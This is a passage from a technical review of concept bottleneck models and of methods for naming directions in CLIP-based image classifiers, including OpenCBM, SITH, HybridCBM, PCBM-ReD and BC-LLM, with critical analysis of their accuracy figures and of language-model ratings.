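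In 2023, Chattopadhyay, Pilgrim and Vidal applied a version of this method to CLIP's text embeddings in *Information Maximization Perspective of Orthogonal Matching Pursuit with Applications to Explainable AI*. They decomposed images instead of weights, writing each image's embedding as a weighted sum of a fixed number of the concepts GPT-3 generated for Label-free CBM. They then trained a linear classifier on the coefficients.

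Their version also chooses words slightly differently. It removes from each candidate the part that the chosen words already cover, rescales the result to length one, and compares it with the remainder. This picks the word that will reduce the error most after refitting. With random dictionaries, the two rules recovered the right entries about equally often, but Chattopadhyay and colleagues cite earlier findings that the rescaled rule does better when the entries are strongly correlated, as CLIP's text embeddings are.

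Decomposing ImageNet's 1.28 million training images into 50 concepts each took about 40 hours on one graphics processor. OpenCBM decomposes only one vector per class, or 200 for the bird dataset, so refitting after every word would add very little computing time.

Refitting does not help if the embeddings are inaccurate. Liang, Michielssen and Fattahi considered an ideal case in which the true concept vectors are at right angles to one another and an image is exactly a sum of k of them. They proved that moving each vector by at most a small distance ε can raise the expected squared error by an amount proportional to (k − 1)ε².

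### What a negative coefficient means

In the example, "forest" joined the list of missing concepts with a coefficient of −0.5. The loop ranks words by absolute cosine, so it can select a word that points directly away from the remainder. An image that matches "forest" gets a lower score for the class. The list of missing concepts can therefore include words that count against the class, and readers can't identify them from the words alone.

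*Representing visual classification as a linear combination of words* (2023) uses linear regression to fit a trained classifier's weights with word embeddings, a forerunner of OpenCBM's rebuilding step. With two classes, the sign of a word's coefficient is easy to read. When the classes were "malignant" and "benign", a positive coefficient meant that the word pointed to malignancy, and a negative one meant that it pointed to a benign result.

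With 200 classes, a concept's coefficient for one class only has meaning relative to its coefficients for the others. Adding 2 to the coefficient of "red" for every species raises all the scores for an image by the same amount, so the predictions don't change. Large enough additions would make every coefficient positive.

Training determines the signs of the coefficients. For each image, the cross-entropy loss pushes the correct class's weights in one direction and the other classes' weights in the opposite direction by the same total amount. The average of the 200 weight vectors therefore stays near zero, where the random starting values put it. Because least squares is linear, each word's coefficients also average about zero across the species. A word that counts in favour of some species must therefore count against others, and a coefficient of −0.5 for "forest" means that the word counts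 for less in that species than in the average one.

Negative coefficients also arise when words overlap. For example, if two near-synonyms have embeddings (1, 0) and (0.96, 0.28), least squares rebuilds the vector (0, 1) by giving the first a coefficient of −3.43 and the second 3.57. The first word has a cosine of zero with the vector, so its large coefficient does not indicate a relation to the class and only cancels most of the second word's contribution.

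For images, Chattopadhyay and colleagues interpret a negative coefficient as meaning that the concept is absent. Their decomposition of a photograph of a tiger gave negative coefficients to "salty flavor" and "witch". Both are absent, but so is nearly every other concept in the bank, and the method presumably selected these two because they reduced the error. SpLiCE avoids such entries by allowing only positive coefficients.

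### Accuracy with and without the remainder

On the bird photographs, Tan and colleagues report 83.3% for OpenCBM, compared with 74.3% for Label-free CBM and 71.8% for LaBo. Their black-box baseline, the same ResNet18 trained without CLIP's prototypes, reached 79.9%.

The 83.3% almost certainly includes the unnamed remainder. Tan and colleagues write that the model's full performance requires the term g · rₖ, and the figure varies with the alignment weight used in training, which takes place before any words are chosen. It is the accuracy of the trained classifier and would be the same if the word list were empty. Label-free CBM predicts only from its named concepts, so the nine-point lead over it does not compare two sets of explanations. The gain of 3.4 points over the black box shows that CLIP's prototypes help to train an encoder, which is useful but separate from naming.

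### Removing a species' name

Tan and colleagues also tested whether directions in the trained classifier match CLIP's words. They removed a word from the weights of every class by subtracting the best multiple of its embedding. For an embedding t of length one, the new weights are vₖ − (vₖ · t) t, and they give an image the score

vₖ · (g − (g · t) t).

The classifier behaves as though direction t were missing from every image. Tan and colleagues suggest using this to measure how much a model relies on backgrounds such as sky or trees, without listing them as concepts beforehand.

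Tan and colleagues removed the 200 species names one at a time. On average over three trained models, 173.6 species lost accuracy when their own name was removed. This is good evidence that the alignment carried over to text, since the training used no words. They think the other species were unaffected because bird names alone are weak evidence even in CLIP's own space. A larger CLIP than theirs identifies only 50.54% of these birds from their names.

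However, the count does not measure how specific the effect is. Removing "Sooty Albatross" greatly reduced accuracy for that species but also raised or lowered the accuracy of others. If the vectors for "crow" and "raven" had a cosine of 0.9, removing one would take away 81% of the other's squared length. Counting how many species lose accuracy when a different species' name is removed would show how much the effect depends on the right name.

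### "Tree" and "melodious song"

To test the discovery loop, Tan and colleagues started with the concepts from Label-free CBM and searched two candidate banks. One was LaBo's list, and the other had 2,000 phrases that a language model gave when asked for the ten most important features of each species. For the yellow-breasted chat, an American songbird, the first few discoveries included "tree" from LaBo's list and "melodious song" from the language model's phrases.

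Tan and colleagues suggest that the existing visual phrases were not accurate enough, so the loop made up for this with more diverse concepts. They think such discoveries could give experts ideas. "Tree" might well describe something in the photographs, because a classifier can learn a bird's usual background. "Melodious song", like the bird calls in earlier word lists, can at best stand in for something visible.

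The words may also be close to chance matches. In a space with 1,024 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and an unrelated word is typically about 0.03, and the best of 10,000 such words would reach about 0.12. CLIP's embeddings are not evenly spread, so the real figure would differ. Subtracting a word with a cosine of 0.12 removes only about 1.5% of the remainder's squared length, but the loop adds it to the list as it would a perfect match. The case study omits the cosines and signs, so "melodious song" could even be evidence against the chat.

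A word could also fit the remainder well without mattering to any prediction. The loop treats all directions in the weights equally, but image features vary much more along some than others. The remainder's effect on the scores depends on the typical size of g · rₖ across images, so even a long remainder contributes little if it lies where the features hardly vary. Removing "tree" from the classifier and checking the accuracy on chats would test this directly, and OpenCBM already has the tool for it.

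### A thousand phrases in 1,024 dimensions

To show the effect of adding concepts, Tan and colleagues rebuilt the classifier from random subsets of LaBo's list and dropped the remainder. The list has 50 phrases for each of 200 species, or 10,000 in all. A 10% subset therefore has 1,000 phrases, slightly fewer than the embeddings' 1,024 dimensions.

| Share of LaBo's list | Phrases | Accuracy | Squared error of the rebuilt weights | Error expected from random directions |
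|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 44.1% | 287.67 | 287.7 (set to match) |
| 6% | 600 | 61.1% | 232.67 | 232.8 |
| 8% | 800 | 64.0% | 138.1 | 123.0 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 80.3% | 68.1 | 13.2 |
| 20% | 2,000 | 82.94% | 32.35 | 0 |

A fifth of the phrases in LaBo's list is enough to beat LaBo's 71.8%. Tan and colleagues conclude that the list is redundant, but the same result would be expected if the phrases had nothing to do with birds.

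Any 1,024 linearly independent words can rebuild any set of weights, just as they can preserve the whole image embedding, whatever the words mean. For a two-dimensional example, let "teapot" be (1, 0) and "gravel" be (0.6, 0.8). The weights (0.5, 0.4) for some bird then equal 0.2 × "teapot" + 0.5 × "gravel". The rebuilt classifier gives every photograph the same score as the original, but it explains the bird using only the words "teapot" and "gravel". With 1,000 independent phrases, only 24 dimensions of the weights cannot be represented.

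The last column of the table applies this argument to shorter lists. On average, k random directions in d dimensions capture a share k/d of a vector's squared length, so the error should fall linearly as phrases are added and reach zero at k = d. *VLG-CBM* (2024) proves a similar result for classifiers trained on random concept scores, and *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports the same effect for random projections of image embeddings.

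The total squared length of the weights is unknown, so the column uses 562, the value that makes the first row match. The measured error then follows the random line closely up to 800 phrases and falls more slowly after that, probably because real phrases overlap. There is no evidence in this range that phrases about birds rebuild bird weights better than arbitrary vectors would. The first few dozen phrases might have done better, but the smallest subset already has 500.

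With 2,000 phrases, the error should be zero unless the embeddings don't cover every dimension or the fitting stopped early. The remaining error lowers accuracy by less than half a point, which supports the point that much of a remainder can be irrelevant to predictions.

Tan and colleagues show how the model scores a photograph of a yellow-breasted chat. The concepts include "small, black and white spider" and "widow is slightly flattened", presumably because GPT-3 mistook a bird called the chuck-will's-widow for a spider. When they increased the list from three to five phrases per species, accuracy on the chat rose from 50% to 94.4%. The new phrases for the chat included "beautiful yellow color", but the whole list also grew from 600 to 1,000 phrases, so that phrase may not explain the improvement.

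Short lists would be a better test of the words, and OpenCBM does poorly on them. With 500 phrases it reached 44.1% accuracy, while Yan and colleagues reached 60.27% on the same birds with 32 attributes. The image encoders differ, but the main reason is probably that Yan and colleagues trained a new classifier on the labels, while OpenCBM only imitates existing weights. Training on the labels concentrates on the directions that separate the birds, instead of approximating the weights in every direction.

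### Naming the parts of CLIP itself

The same technique can describe neurons inside CLIP's image encoder. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, found that each neuron's effect on the final embedding through later layers lies mostly along a single direction. They used orthogonal matching pursuit to write that direction as a sum of text embeddings, with candidates such as the 30,000 most common English words.

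Some results are easy to recognise. One neuron's top words were "snowy", "frost", "closings" and "advent". Another had "motorhome", "yacht", "cirrus" and "cabriolet", and the images that affected it most included both cars and boats. A single nearest word would have captured only one of the two. But short lists were incomplete. When Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the neurons' directions with sums of texts, they needed 128 texts per neuron to come close to CLIP's original accuracy.

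They tested the words by using them to fool CLIP. For a pair of classes, they collected words that influential neurons associated with the wrong class, and generated pictures that combined these words with the right class. For dogs and deer, an average of 22.7 out of 100 pictures fooled CLIP, compared with 3.3 for pictures based on the words most similar to the difference between the two class names, and 0.3 for pictures based on random neurons. The success rate for four other pairs was lower, between 5.3 and 8.0 out of 100, but still the highest of the methods compared.

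Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, name even smaller parts using only the weights. Their method, SITH, examines attention heads, which move information between parts of an image. Each head multiplies its input by a fixed matrix. The singular value decomposition, a standard factorisation, splits this matrix into pairs of input and output directions, ordered by strength. SITH then names each output direction.

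1. Map the direction into the space shared by images and text. Centre it and the candidates as SpLiCE does.
2. Choose the word with the largest dot product with the direction.
3. Refit the coefficients of all the chosen words, allowing none below zero, and compute the remainder.
4. Score every other candidate by its dot product with the remainder plus λ times its average similarity to the words already chosen. Add the best one and return to step 3, until there are K words.

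The λ term, with λ usually set to 0.3, keeps the words related to one another. Without it, the words reconstructed the direction well but often had little in common. Taking the K nearest words gave consistent sets that missed much of the direction, and increasing K hardly helped. For one direction, the five words were "two girls", "doublepack", "two combatants", "comedy duos" and "two credit cards". None would be a good name alone, but together they clearly indicate the number two.

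The best candidate bank was ConceptNet, which has 1.35 million terms in several languages. It gave more accurate reconstructions than SpLiCE's 15,000 entries. Bhalla and colleagues had removed near-duplicates from the SpLiCE bank, and Gentile and colleagues argue that removing them loses distinctions such as the one between "cherry red" and "scarlet red". Even with ConceptNet and 50 words, some directions could not be fully reconstructed.

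The strongest evidence for SITH's names comes from an experiment on photographs of birds against backgrounds that don't match their habitats. A language model was given the five words for each of 4,096 directions, but no images, and marked the directions whose words were about backgrounds or places. Deleting the marked directions raised CLIP's accuracy from 73.5% to 82.7% overall, and from 47.9% to 70.6% on the hardest combination of bird and background. Deleting the same number of directions at random slightly lowered both accuracies. The words therefore identified directions that did respond to backgrounds, although this needs much less precision than telling two species apart.

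## Names written by a model instead of looked up: HybridCBM and descriptions of top images (2025 and 2026)

Res-CBM, OpenCBM and SITH all pick names from a list, so they can't return a phrase that isn't on it. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups had a language model write the name instead. One approach trains a model to turn a vector into a phrase. Another gives a model the images that activate a direction, or descriptions of them, and asks what they have in common. Both approaches can produce phrases that nobody thought to list, but those phrases can also be fluent and wrong.

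### HybridCBM's two banks

HybridCBM, which Liu and colleagues presented in 2025, scores images on a static bank of phrases and a dynamic bank of learned vectors. The two banks are the same size by default. For the static bank, GPT-3.5 writes phrases about each class, as GPT-3 does for LaBo. HybridCBM keeps a few phrases per class, chosen at random or with LaBo's selection rule, and the phrase embeddings stay fixed. The learned vectors start at random values, and every class gets the same number.

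The class scores have the same form as in Res-CBM, A W f + B U f. But Res-CBM trains A as though the learned vectors did not exist, while HybridCBM trains A, B and U at the same time. Only the loss discourages the vectors from repeating what the phrases already cover:

L = L_cls + L_dis + 0.1 · L_ort + 0.01 · L_align.

- L_cls is the cross-entropy of the class predictions.
- L_dis ties each vector to its class. For an image f of class k, it is −f · c + β |0.85 − tₖ · c|, where tₖ is the embedding of the class name and c is a random draw from a normal distribution fitted to the class's vectors. All three have length one. For images of other classes, the formula reverses the sign.
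- L_ort is the average absolute cosine between vectors of the same class, plus the average absolute cosine between learned vectors and static phrases. It keeps the two banks apart.
- L_align is the Sinkhorn divergence, which measures how far the learned vectors would have to move, as a group, to cover the embeddings of the static phrases.

The value 0.85 comes from Label-free CBM, which used it as an upper limit and deleted any phrase whose similarity to a class name exceeded it. In L_dis it is a target, because the second term is lowest when the similarity is exactly 0.85. The loss can therefore pull a vector very close to the name of its own class, which is the least informative meaning it could have.

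L_ort and L_align also work against each other. CLIP's text embeddings all lie in one narrow region, and a vector at right angles to every static phrase is outside it, so L_ort pushes the learned vectors out of the region that L_align pulls them toward.

### The translator

Once training ends, a separate model turns each learned vector into words. Liu and colleagues gave this "translator" the architecture of GPT-2, an early language model, with 12 layers, and trained it from scratch on 1.74 million pairs of an embedding and a text. About a third are captions from MSCOCO, a collection of captioned photographs, paired with the embeddings of the photographs. The rest are ConceptNet statements such as "cat is an animal" and phrases that a language model had written about classes, all paired with their text embeddings. For an embedding e and a text of n words, the loss is

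−(1/n) Σ log P(wordᵢ | earlier words, e).

The translator thus learns from both sides of the modality gap. This is sensible because a learned vector may lie on either side or in between. But its training data contain no learned vectors, and it produces a phrase for any vector it receives, with no way to indicate that none fits.

The translator's training texts also influence what it writes. In one illustration, the learned concepts for a warbler include "yellowish throat", but also "high-pitched in the trees" and "lays 3-5 eggs", which a vector learned from photographs cannot measure. Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) argue in *Caption Bottleneck Models* that the learned vectors still depend on the static phrases through the alignment loss, and that the names are only as good as the translator.

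The phrase is only a label. The classifier keeps using the learned vector, and a wrong translation does not change any prediction.

### Accuracy and names

Liu and colleagues report that HybridCBM, using the ViT-L/14 version of CLIP, averaged 86.83% accuracy over 11 datasets, compared with 86.84% for their linear probe. With one training image per class, HybridCBM reached 58.64% and the probe 52.30%, probably because the phrases and class names add knowledge that a single image doesn't contain.

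They also set out to assess the "understandability, visual relevance and factual accuracy" of the learned concepts. They did not score these three qualities separately. Instead, they collected two kinds of yes-or-no rating on the bird dataset:

- A language model receives a phrase and a species, and answers whether the phrase describes the species or relates to it. The paper names GPT-3.5 as the rater, while its supplement names GPT-4.
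- GPT-4o receives one photograph of each species and the five concepts that contribute most to its classification, and answers whether each concept relates to the photograph.

The paper gives no total for the second rating, but five concepts for each of 200 species make 1,000 answers. The table shows the results as Liu and colleagues added the parts of the loss one by one. The accuracies also appear to be for the birds.

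| Concepts | Accuracy | Phrase fits the species | Phrase fits the photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned with L_cls only | 84.60% | about 1% | 4.7% |
| L_dis added | 84.36% | 30.0% | 34.8% |
| L_ort added | 84.29% | 28.9% | 34.1% |
| L_align added | 84.54% | 32.8% | 46.2% |
| Static phrases, LaBo's selection | – | 38.3% | 48.5% |
| Static phrases, random selection | – | 30.9% | 47.3% |

(The paper prints the two lowest ratings as 0.01 and 0.047 among percentages. They must be fractions, because 1,000 answers cannot yield 0.047%.)

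Accuracy hardly changed while the second rating rose from 4.7%, when almost all the names were nonsense, to 46.2%, when they were about as good as the static phrases. L_align also moved the vectors away from the class names. The average cosine between a class's mean vector and its name fell from 0.72 without L_align to 0.40 with it, still well above the 0.19 for the static phrases.

The same pattern appeared when the size of the dynamic bank varied. With 20 concepts per class, average accuracy over ten datasets rose from 84.93% with phrases alone to 87.24% with learned vectors alone, slightly above the probe's 87.09%. On the birds, the share of names that GPT-4o accepted fell from 46.2% with static and dynamic banks of equal size to 39.0% with learned vectors alone. Liu and colleagues think the translator works poorly when there are few static phrases for the vectors to align with.

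*Concept-wise Attention for Fine-grained Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) rejects learned concepts for lacking "semantic clarity" and returns to written phrases. To reduce made-up details, it has GPT-3.5 base the phrases on reference texts about each class, collected from specialist websites.

### Describing the images that activate a direction

Another way to name a direction is to look at the images it responds to. *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (2026) calls this the most common way to name the units of a sparse autoencoder, which can number more than 100,000. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to express an embedding as a sum of a few directions from a large set. Training pushes most weights in the sum to zero, in the hope that each direction will stand for one concept.

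*Concepts from Representations*, by Gong, Zhang and Dou, builds a classifier this way. They published the method, PCBM-ReD, in January 2026.

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the CLIP embeddings of the training images. It approximates each embedding as V u, where the columns of V are the learned directions and most entries of u are zero. There are four times as many directions as dimensions.
2. For each direction, find the 20 images with the largest entries in u. A vision-language model, Llama 3.2, first reasons about what each image shows and then describes its appearance without naming the class.
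3. Give the 20 descriptions to DeepSeek-V3, a language model that does not see the images, and ask for ten phrases that might express what they have in common.
4. Have DeepSeek-V3 score each phrase from 1 to 10, and keep those above 6.
5. Select the phrases that together best rebuild the image embeddings.
6. Write each image's embedding as a weighted sum of these phrases with orthogonal matching pursuit, discard the remainder, and train a linear classifier on the sum.

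The instructions for step 4 call for visible details that separate the classes and warn against "shortcuts" such as the background. This makes the explanations cleaner but not necessarily more accurate. If a direction responds to the sea behind a gull, this screening removes the correct name. But the sea still affects the image's embedding, and step 6 may express part of that effect through phrases about birds.

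### The selection rule

Step 5 looks for the set of phrases C that minimises

Σᵢ min_β ‖Iᵢ − Σ β_c t_c‖²,

where Iᵢ is the embedding of image i, the inner sum runs over the phrases c in C, and t_c is the embedding of phrase c. The inner minimum finds the best weights for one image, and the outer sum adds up the errors that remain. A greedy search adds one phrase at a time.

The search follows the rule that Chattopadhyay and colleagues used to decompose single images, but chooses one list for the whole dataset. If t⊥ is the part of a candidate's embedding at right angles to the phrases chosen so far, adding the phrase lowers the total error by

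Σᵢ (Iᵢ · t⊥)² / ‖t⊥‖².

The search adds the phrase with the largest reduction and drops any phrase for which t⊥ is zero, because it repeats what the others cover. (The printed algorithm maximises the error in its first step, evidently a misprint.)

The rule does not use class labels. It favours phrases that account for a lot of variation between images, whether or not that variation separates the classes. It might therefore choose a phrase about posture or lighting over one about a small mark that distinguishes two species.

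### Accuracy from hundreds of phrases

PCBM-ReD averaged 86.97% over the same 11 datasets, compared with 87.38% for the linear probe and the 83.39% that Gong and colleagues report for Res-CBM. It came closest to the probe on everyday images and trailed it most on skin lesions, by 1.8 points. Gong and colleagues suspect that general-purpose models lack the vocabulary to describe skin tumours.

But according to the appendix, the decomposition uses at least 650 phrases for every image, and this CLIP model's embeddings have 768 dimensions. On average, 650 random directions would capture about 85% of an embedding's squared length, so almost any set of that many phrases should bring accuracy close to the probe's.

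Zero-shot results support this reading. When Gong and colleagues classified images by comparing the rebuilt embeddings with the class names, they got an average accuracy of 69.73%, compared with 69.69% for the original embeddings. The two differed by at most 0.3 points on any dataset. The sums of phrases are evidently close copies of the embeddings, but an explanation that shows only the top three phrases leaves out hundreds of others.

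Shorter lists are better evidence that the phrases matter. In tests on the birds and both CIFAR datasets, accuracy levelled off at about 300 phrases. PCBM-ReD's phrases did better than both phrases written from class names alone and common WordNet terms. The selection rule also beat random choice, most clearly when the list was short.

### What the volunteers judged

Gong and colleagues asked 39 volunteers to rate explanations from PCBM-ReD, from LaBo, and from a version of PCBM-ReD without the scoring in step 4. Each volunteer saw ten correctly classified images with their top phrases, and rated three statements from 1 to 5:

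- The explanations are visually identifiable features.
- They faithfully describe the image.
- There is a clear causal relationship between the explanation and the prediction.

The full method scored highest on all three, and the differences were statistically significant. But LaBo did better on food. Gong and colleagues think the vision-language model did poorly at describing a dish without naming it, whereas LaBo's phrases could include ingredients and cooking methods.

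The volunteers could judge whether a phrase suited a picture, but not whether it caused the prediction, so the third statement measures how plausible the explanation seems. Some phrases would not even seem plausible, such as "a dark brown creature with black and white stripes", which was among the top three for a photograph of a Tibetan terrier.

### Treating the name as a hypothesis

De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, also name the directions of a sparse autoencoder, but they show the naming model, GPT-4.1, images that do not activate a direction as well as images that do. It receives ten that strongly activate the direction, with the relevant regions highlighted, and ten that do not activate it. Half of the second group are the images most similar to the first. If all the gulls in both groups stand by the sea, "sea"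 cannot explain why only the first group activates the direction.

De Santis and colleagues call a name "only a hypothesis", and they train a new detector for the named concept instead of using the direction's own activations as concept scores. The detector learns from up to 1,000 images that GPT-4.1 has labeled for whether the concept is present. Even if the name describes the direction incorrectly, the detector can still learn the concept it names. With about five concepts per prediction, the resulting model classified 73.70% of the birds correctly, compared with 76.67% for the original network.

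The highlighting caused some mistakes of its own. When it marked the skin around a mole, GPT-4.1 sometimes gave names about skin tone.

### Classifying from captions alone

A caption bottleneck model, which Cagliyan and colleagues introduced in July 2026, has no vectors to name, because its classifier only receives text.

1. A vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, writes several captions for each image, usually five. The prompt lists attributes to cover, such as colour, shape and markings, and discourages naming the class.
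2. A script replaces any class name or broader category that slips through with a neutral term such as "the object".
3. RoBERTa, a text model, learns to predict the class from a caption. For a new image, the method averages the class scores of all its captions.
4. To find concepts, the method deletes phrases from the captions of correctly classified training images. A phrase's importance is the drop in the correct class's score when it disappears, or zero if the score rises.
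5. Phrases with similar meanings form groups. The most central phrase names each group, and the total importance of its phrases determines its rank.

Restricting the classifier to text cost accuracy on most datasets. HybridCBM, which does use image embeddings, serves as a comparison here.

| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Birds | Food | Flowers | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions only | 96.42% | 81.14% | 76.92% | 93.68% | 84.23% | 73.90% |
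| HybridCBM | 97.93% | 86.22% | 84.25% | 92.62% | 99.23% | 83.67% |

The 15-point gap on flowers may reflect differences that are hard to put into words, but captions can also omit things that are easy to describe. The two models also use different image encoders, so the gaps do not measure how much visual information is hard to describe.

Cagliyan and colleagues call the design leakage-free because training the classifier cannot alter the captions. This prevents training from shifting concept scores towards the class, but it does not rule out other kinds of leakage. Qwen3-VL might recognise a species and then describe what that species usually looks like, including a wing bar that the photograph does not show. If its captions tended to use "crimson" for one species and "red" for another, RoBERTa could also learn that difference in wording.

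In one test, Cagliyan and colleagues added the most important phrase of the correct class to the captions of images from the 20 most misclassified classes. Accuracy rose from 41.7% to 55.5% on the birds, with similar gains on flowers and CIFAR-100, so the phrases clearly influence the classifier. But the researchers added each phrase whether or not it described the photograph, so the test does not show that the phrases were accurate descriptions.

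The method cannot explain an existing image classifier, as Cagliyan and colleagues acknowledge. It avoids having a residual instead of naming one.

### One vector, several names

Suppose a residual vector responds to a red spot on a yellow beak, which distinguishes adult herring gulls from common gulls. The candidate bank contains "yellow beak", "red" and "harbour", but no phrase for the spot.

| Method | A name it might return | What goes wrong |
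|---|---|---|
| Nearest word | "yellow beak" | It fits both species |
| Matching pursuit | "yellow beak" and "red" | It would also fit a bird with a red head |
| Translator, on a good day | "yellow beak with a red spot" | Nothing |
| Translator, on a bad day | "nests on cliffs in large colonies" | It is true of many gulls, but the vector cannot measure it |
| Description of the top images | "white and grey bird near water" | The summary misses a small detail |

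A lookup returns a similarity along with the name, so a reader has some reason to doubt "yellow beak" if its cosine with the vector is 0.2. The translator can produce names that aren't on the list, but nothing in its two phrases shows which is more reliable. The description of top images may miss the spot because 20 photographs of herring gulls have much more than that in common. Adding common gulls as inactive images, as De Santis and colleagues would, should make the spot easier to notice.

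Comparing a generated phrase's CLIP scores with the vector's, as CLIP-Dissect does for words, would catch some invented names. The two gulls would probably get similar scores for the cliff phrase but different scores for the vector. The check could also reject a correct name, because CLIP may not recognise a small red spot from its description. Liu and colleagues' published evaluation does not include this comparison.

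### What a language model's rating can establish

Low ratings help identify nonsensical translations. When HybridCBM's vectors were trained only for accuracy, raters rejected almost all their translations, a problem no accuracy figure would have revealed. A high rating shows that a phrase suits a class or a picture, but not that the vector measures what the phrase describes, because the rater sees neither the vector nor its scores.

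In HybridCBM, each learned vector belongs to one class, and the first rating measures only whether the vector's name fits that class. Shuffling the names among the vectors of each class would leave this rating unchanged, even though nearly every name would be on the wrong vector. The GPT-4o rating would change only because different names would reach the top five.

The wording of the question also affects the answer. Liu and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer "yes" if a concept had any relationship with the image. In their example, it answered "yes" to "most abundant albatross species" for a photograph of an albatross, although a photograph can't show how common a species is.

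Ratings also vary greatly between studies. In HybridCBM's evaluation, the rater accepted only 38.3% of the static phrases, even though GPT-3.5 had written them about those species. With the same kind of rating, Cagliyan and colleagues report 92% for their own phrases and 86% for VLG-CBM's, which also came from a language model. The lists differ, but a gap this large suggests that details of the procedure matter too. Cagliyan and colleagues give HybridCBM 46%, which matches its score for fitting the photograph, not the 32.8% for fitting the species.

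Yes-or-no answers about images are not generally reliable either. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* compares answers from LLaVA, an open vision-language model, with human annotations. On the birds, LLaVA's precision (the share of its "yes" answers that are right) averaged 92%, and its recall (the share of present concepts that it finds) averaged 66%. On photographs of celebrities, precision averaged 69% and recall 67%. On computer-generated pictures of simple coloured shapes, both averaged 13%, perhaps because LLaVA had seen few such pictures in training.

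De Santis and colleagues found that even GPT-4.1, a stronger model, matched the human bird labels only 66% of the time when given just the name of an attribute and a grid of 25 photographs. Agreement rose to 69% when it also received 25 example images, and to 74% when it judged the photographs one at a time. Some of the disagreement may come from the annotators, since each label came from a single non-expert and some attributes, such as a red or a rufous belly, are hard to tell apart. Judging one photograph at a time takes 25 times as many requests, which would have raised the cost for the ImageNet concepts from $370 to $9,250.

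## Choosing the next concept by the errors it would correct

The word that most closely matches a residual direction can still hardly change any prediction when it is added as a concept. Since 2023, several research groups have therefore used the model's mistakes to find new concepts, ranking candidates by how much they improve its predictions. The first of these methods classified text, where a language model can both suggest a concept and check each document for it. Later methods classify images.

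### Concepts from misclassified texts

The text bottleneck model in *Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck* (Ludan, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) classifies documents from GPT-4's answers to a list of questions. Each concept has a name, a question and a rule for turning the answer into a number. For "menu variety" in a restaurant review, a wide variety counts as +1, a low variety as −1 and anything else as 0.

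Suppose the model has only the concepts "atmosphere" and "food quality". A three-star review that praises both but complains about the limited menu gets the same scores as a five-star review that praises everything. No classifier could distinguish the two reviews using only these scores, so the method searches for groups of texts that have the same scores but different ratings.

1. For every training text, find the ten texts with the most similar concept scores and average their prediction errors.
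2. Take the 20 texts with the highest averages. If they are too long for GPT-4's prompt, remove texts with the most common label until the rest fit.
3. Give GPT-4 these texts, their labels and the existing concepts, and ask for a new concept that separates the labels. Use a second prompt to repair unclear questions.
4. Have GPT-4 answer the new question for the training texts, and retrain a linear classifier on all the answers.
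5. Keep the concept if it improves predictions on 100 random training texts by more than a set threshold. Return to step 1, for 30 rounds in total.

On three sentiment datasets, accuracy averaged 89.6%, compared with 90.0% for a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 without a bottleneck. On six other tasks, it averaged 74.5%, compared with 82.3% for the fine-tuned GPT-3.5. The gap was widest for fake news, at almost 20 points.

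Three of the researchers also rated the concepts from six datasets. They judged 25% to be redundant and 15% to leak the label, meaning that answering the concept's question amounts to doing the task. Choosing concepts by the errors they correct encourages such leaks, because no concept reduces the error as much as the label itself. In five runs on restaurant reviews, the two most accurate models both had leaking concepts, such as "overall restaurant quality", which is nearly the same as the star rating they had to predict.

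The main weakness is that GPT-4 is given at most 20 texts at a time. A pattern behind hundreds of errors may appear in only one or two of those texts, and a coincidence among the 20 can look like a pattern. The method also never removes a concept it has accepted. When Ludan and colleagues trained on 50 reviews, performance peaked at about five concepts and then fell as the model added overly specific ones like "menu misrepresentation".

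### Replacing concepts one at a time

*Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2024) addresses both problems. Its method, BC-LLM, uses a fixed number of concepts, K, often about five, and repeatedly tries to replace them.

1. Ask a language model for short phrases that describe each text or image, such as "red head". Turn the most predictive phrases into K starting concepts, each a yes-or-no question.
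2. Drop one concept. Draw a random half of the data and fit a classifier on the remaining concepts together with the phrases. The phrases with the largest weights indicate what those concepts miss.
3. Show the language model these phrases and ask for ten candidate concepts, each with a probability that it is the right one.
4. Have the language model answer all ten questions for every text or image.
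5. Pick one candidate, and use the other half of the data to accept it or return to the old concept. Move on to the next concept, and go through the whole list five times.

The language model still reads only a short summary in step 3, but every example in the first half of the data has influenced that summary.

For a single candidate c′ that would replace concept c, the probability of acceptance is

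α = min(1, p(y₂ | y₁, c′, others) / p(y₂ | y₁, c, others)).

Here y₁ and y₂ are the labels of the first and second halves, and "others" are the concepts that stay. Each p is the probability that the model gives to the second half's labels after learning its weights from the first half. BC-LLM always accepts a candidate that predicts these labels better than the old concept. If the log probability is −53.1 with the candidate and −52.0 with the old concept, the ratio is e^−1.1, so BC-LLM accepts the candidate a third of the time. Accepting slightly worse concepts now and then helps the search leave a list that no single replacement would improve. With ten candidates, BC-LLM draws one in proportion to p times the language model's probability for that candidate, and adjusts the ratio accordingly.

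Splitting the data lets the rule test proposals on labels the language model hasn't seen. If the language model had seen all the labels, the same derivation would give a ratio of 1 and BC-LLM would accept every proposal. If it had seen none, most of its proposals would be irrelevant.

Feng and colleagues prove that, as the amount of data grows, the search converges on the lists that predict best, even when the language model's prior is poor. The guarantee covers prediction and treats the language model's answers as fixed, so the search can still choose a question that the model answers wrongly if those answers help prediction.

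They tested BC-LLM on the bird photographs, with a separate task for each of 37 bird families. They did not tell the language model that the labels were species.

| Model | Accuracy with GPT-4o-mini | Accuracy with Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| BC-LLM | 68.0% | 66.5% |
| Concepts from the phrases, without replacement | 64.0% | 58.3% |
| Concepts added from misclassified images | 53.8% | 64.0% |

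A bottleneck with human annotations reached 65.8%, and an ordinary image network 66.4%. The confidence intervals extend five to eight points either way, so BC-LLM's lead over these two is uncertain. Its lead over the method in the last row, which resembles that of Ludan and colleagues, shrank from 14 points to 2.5 with the other language model.

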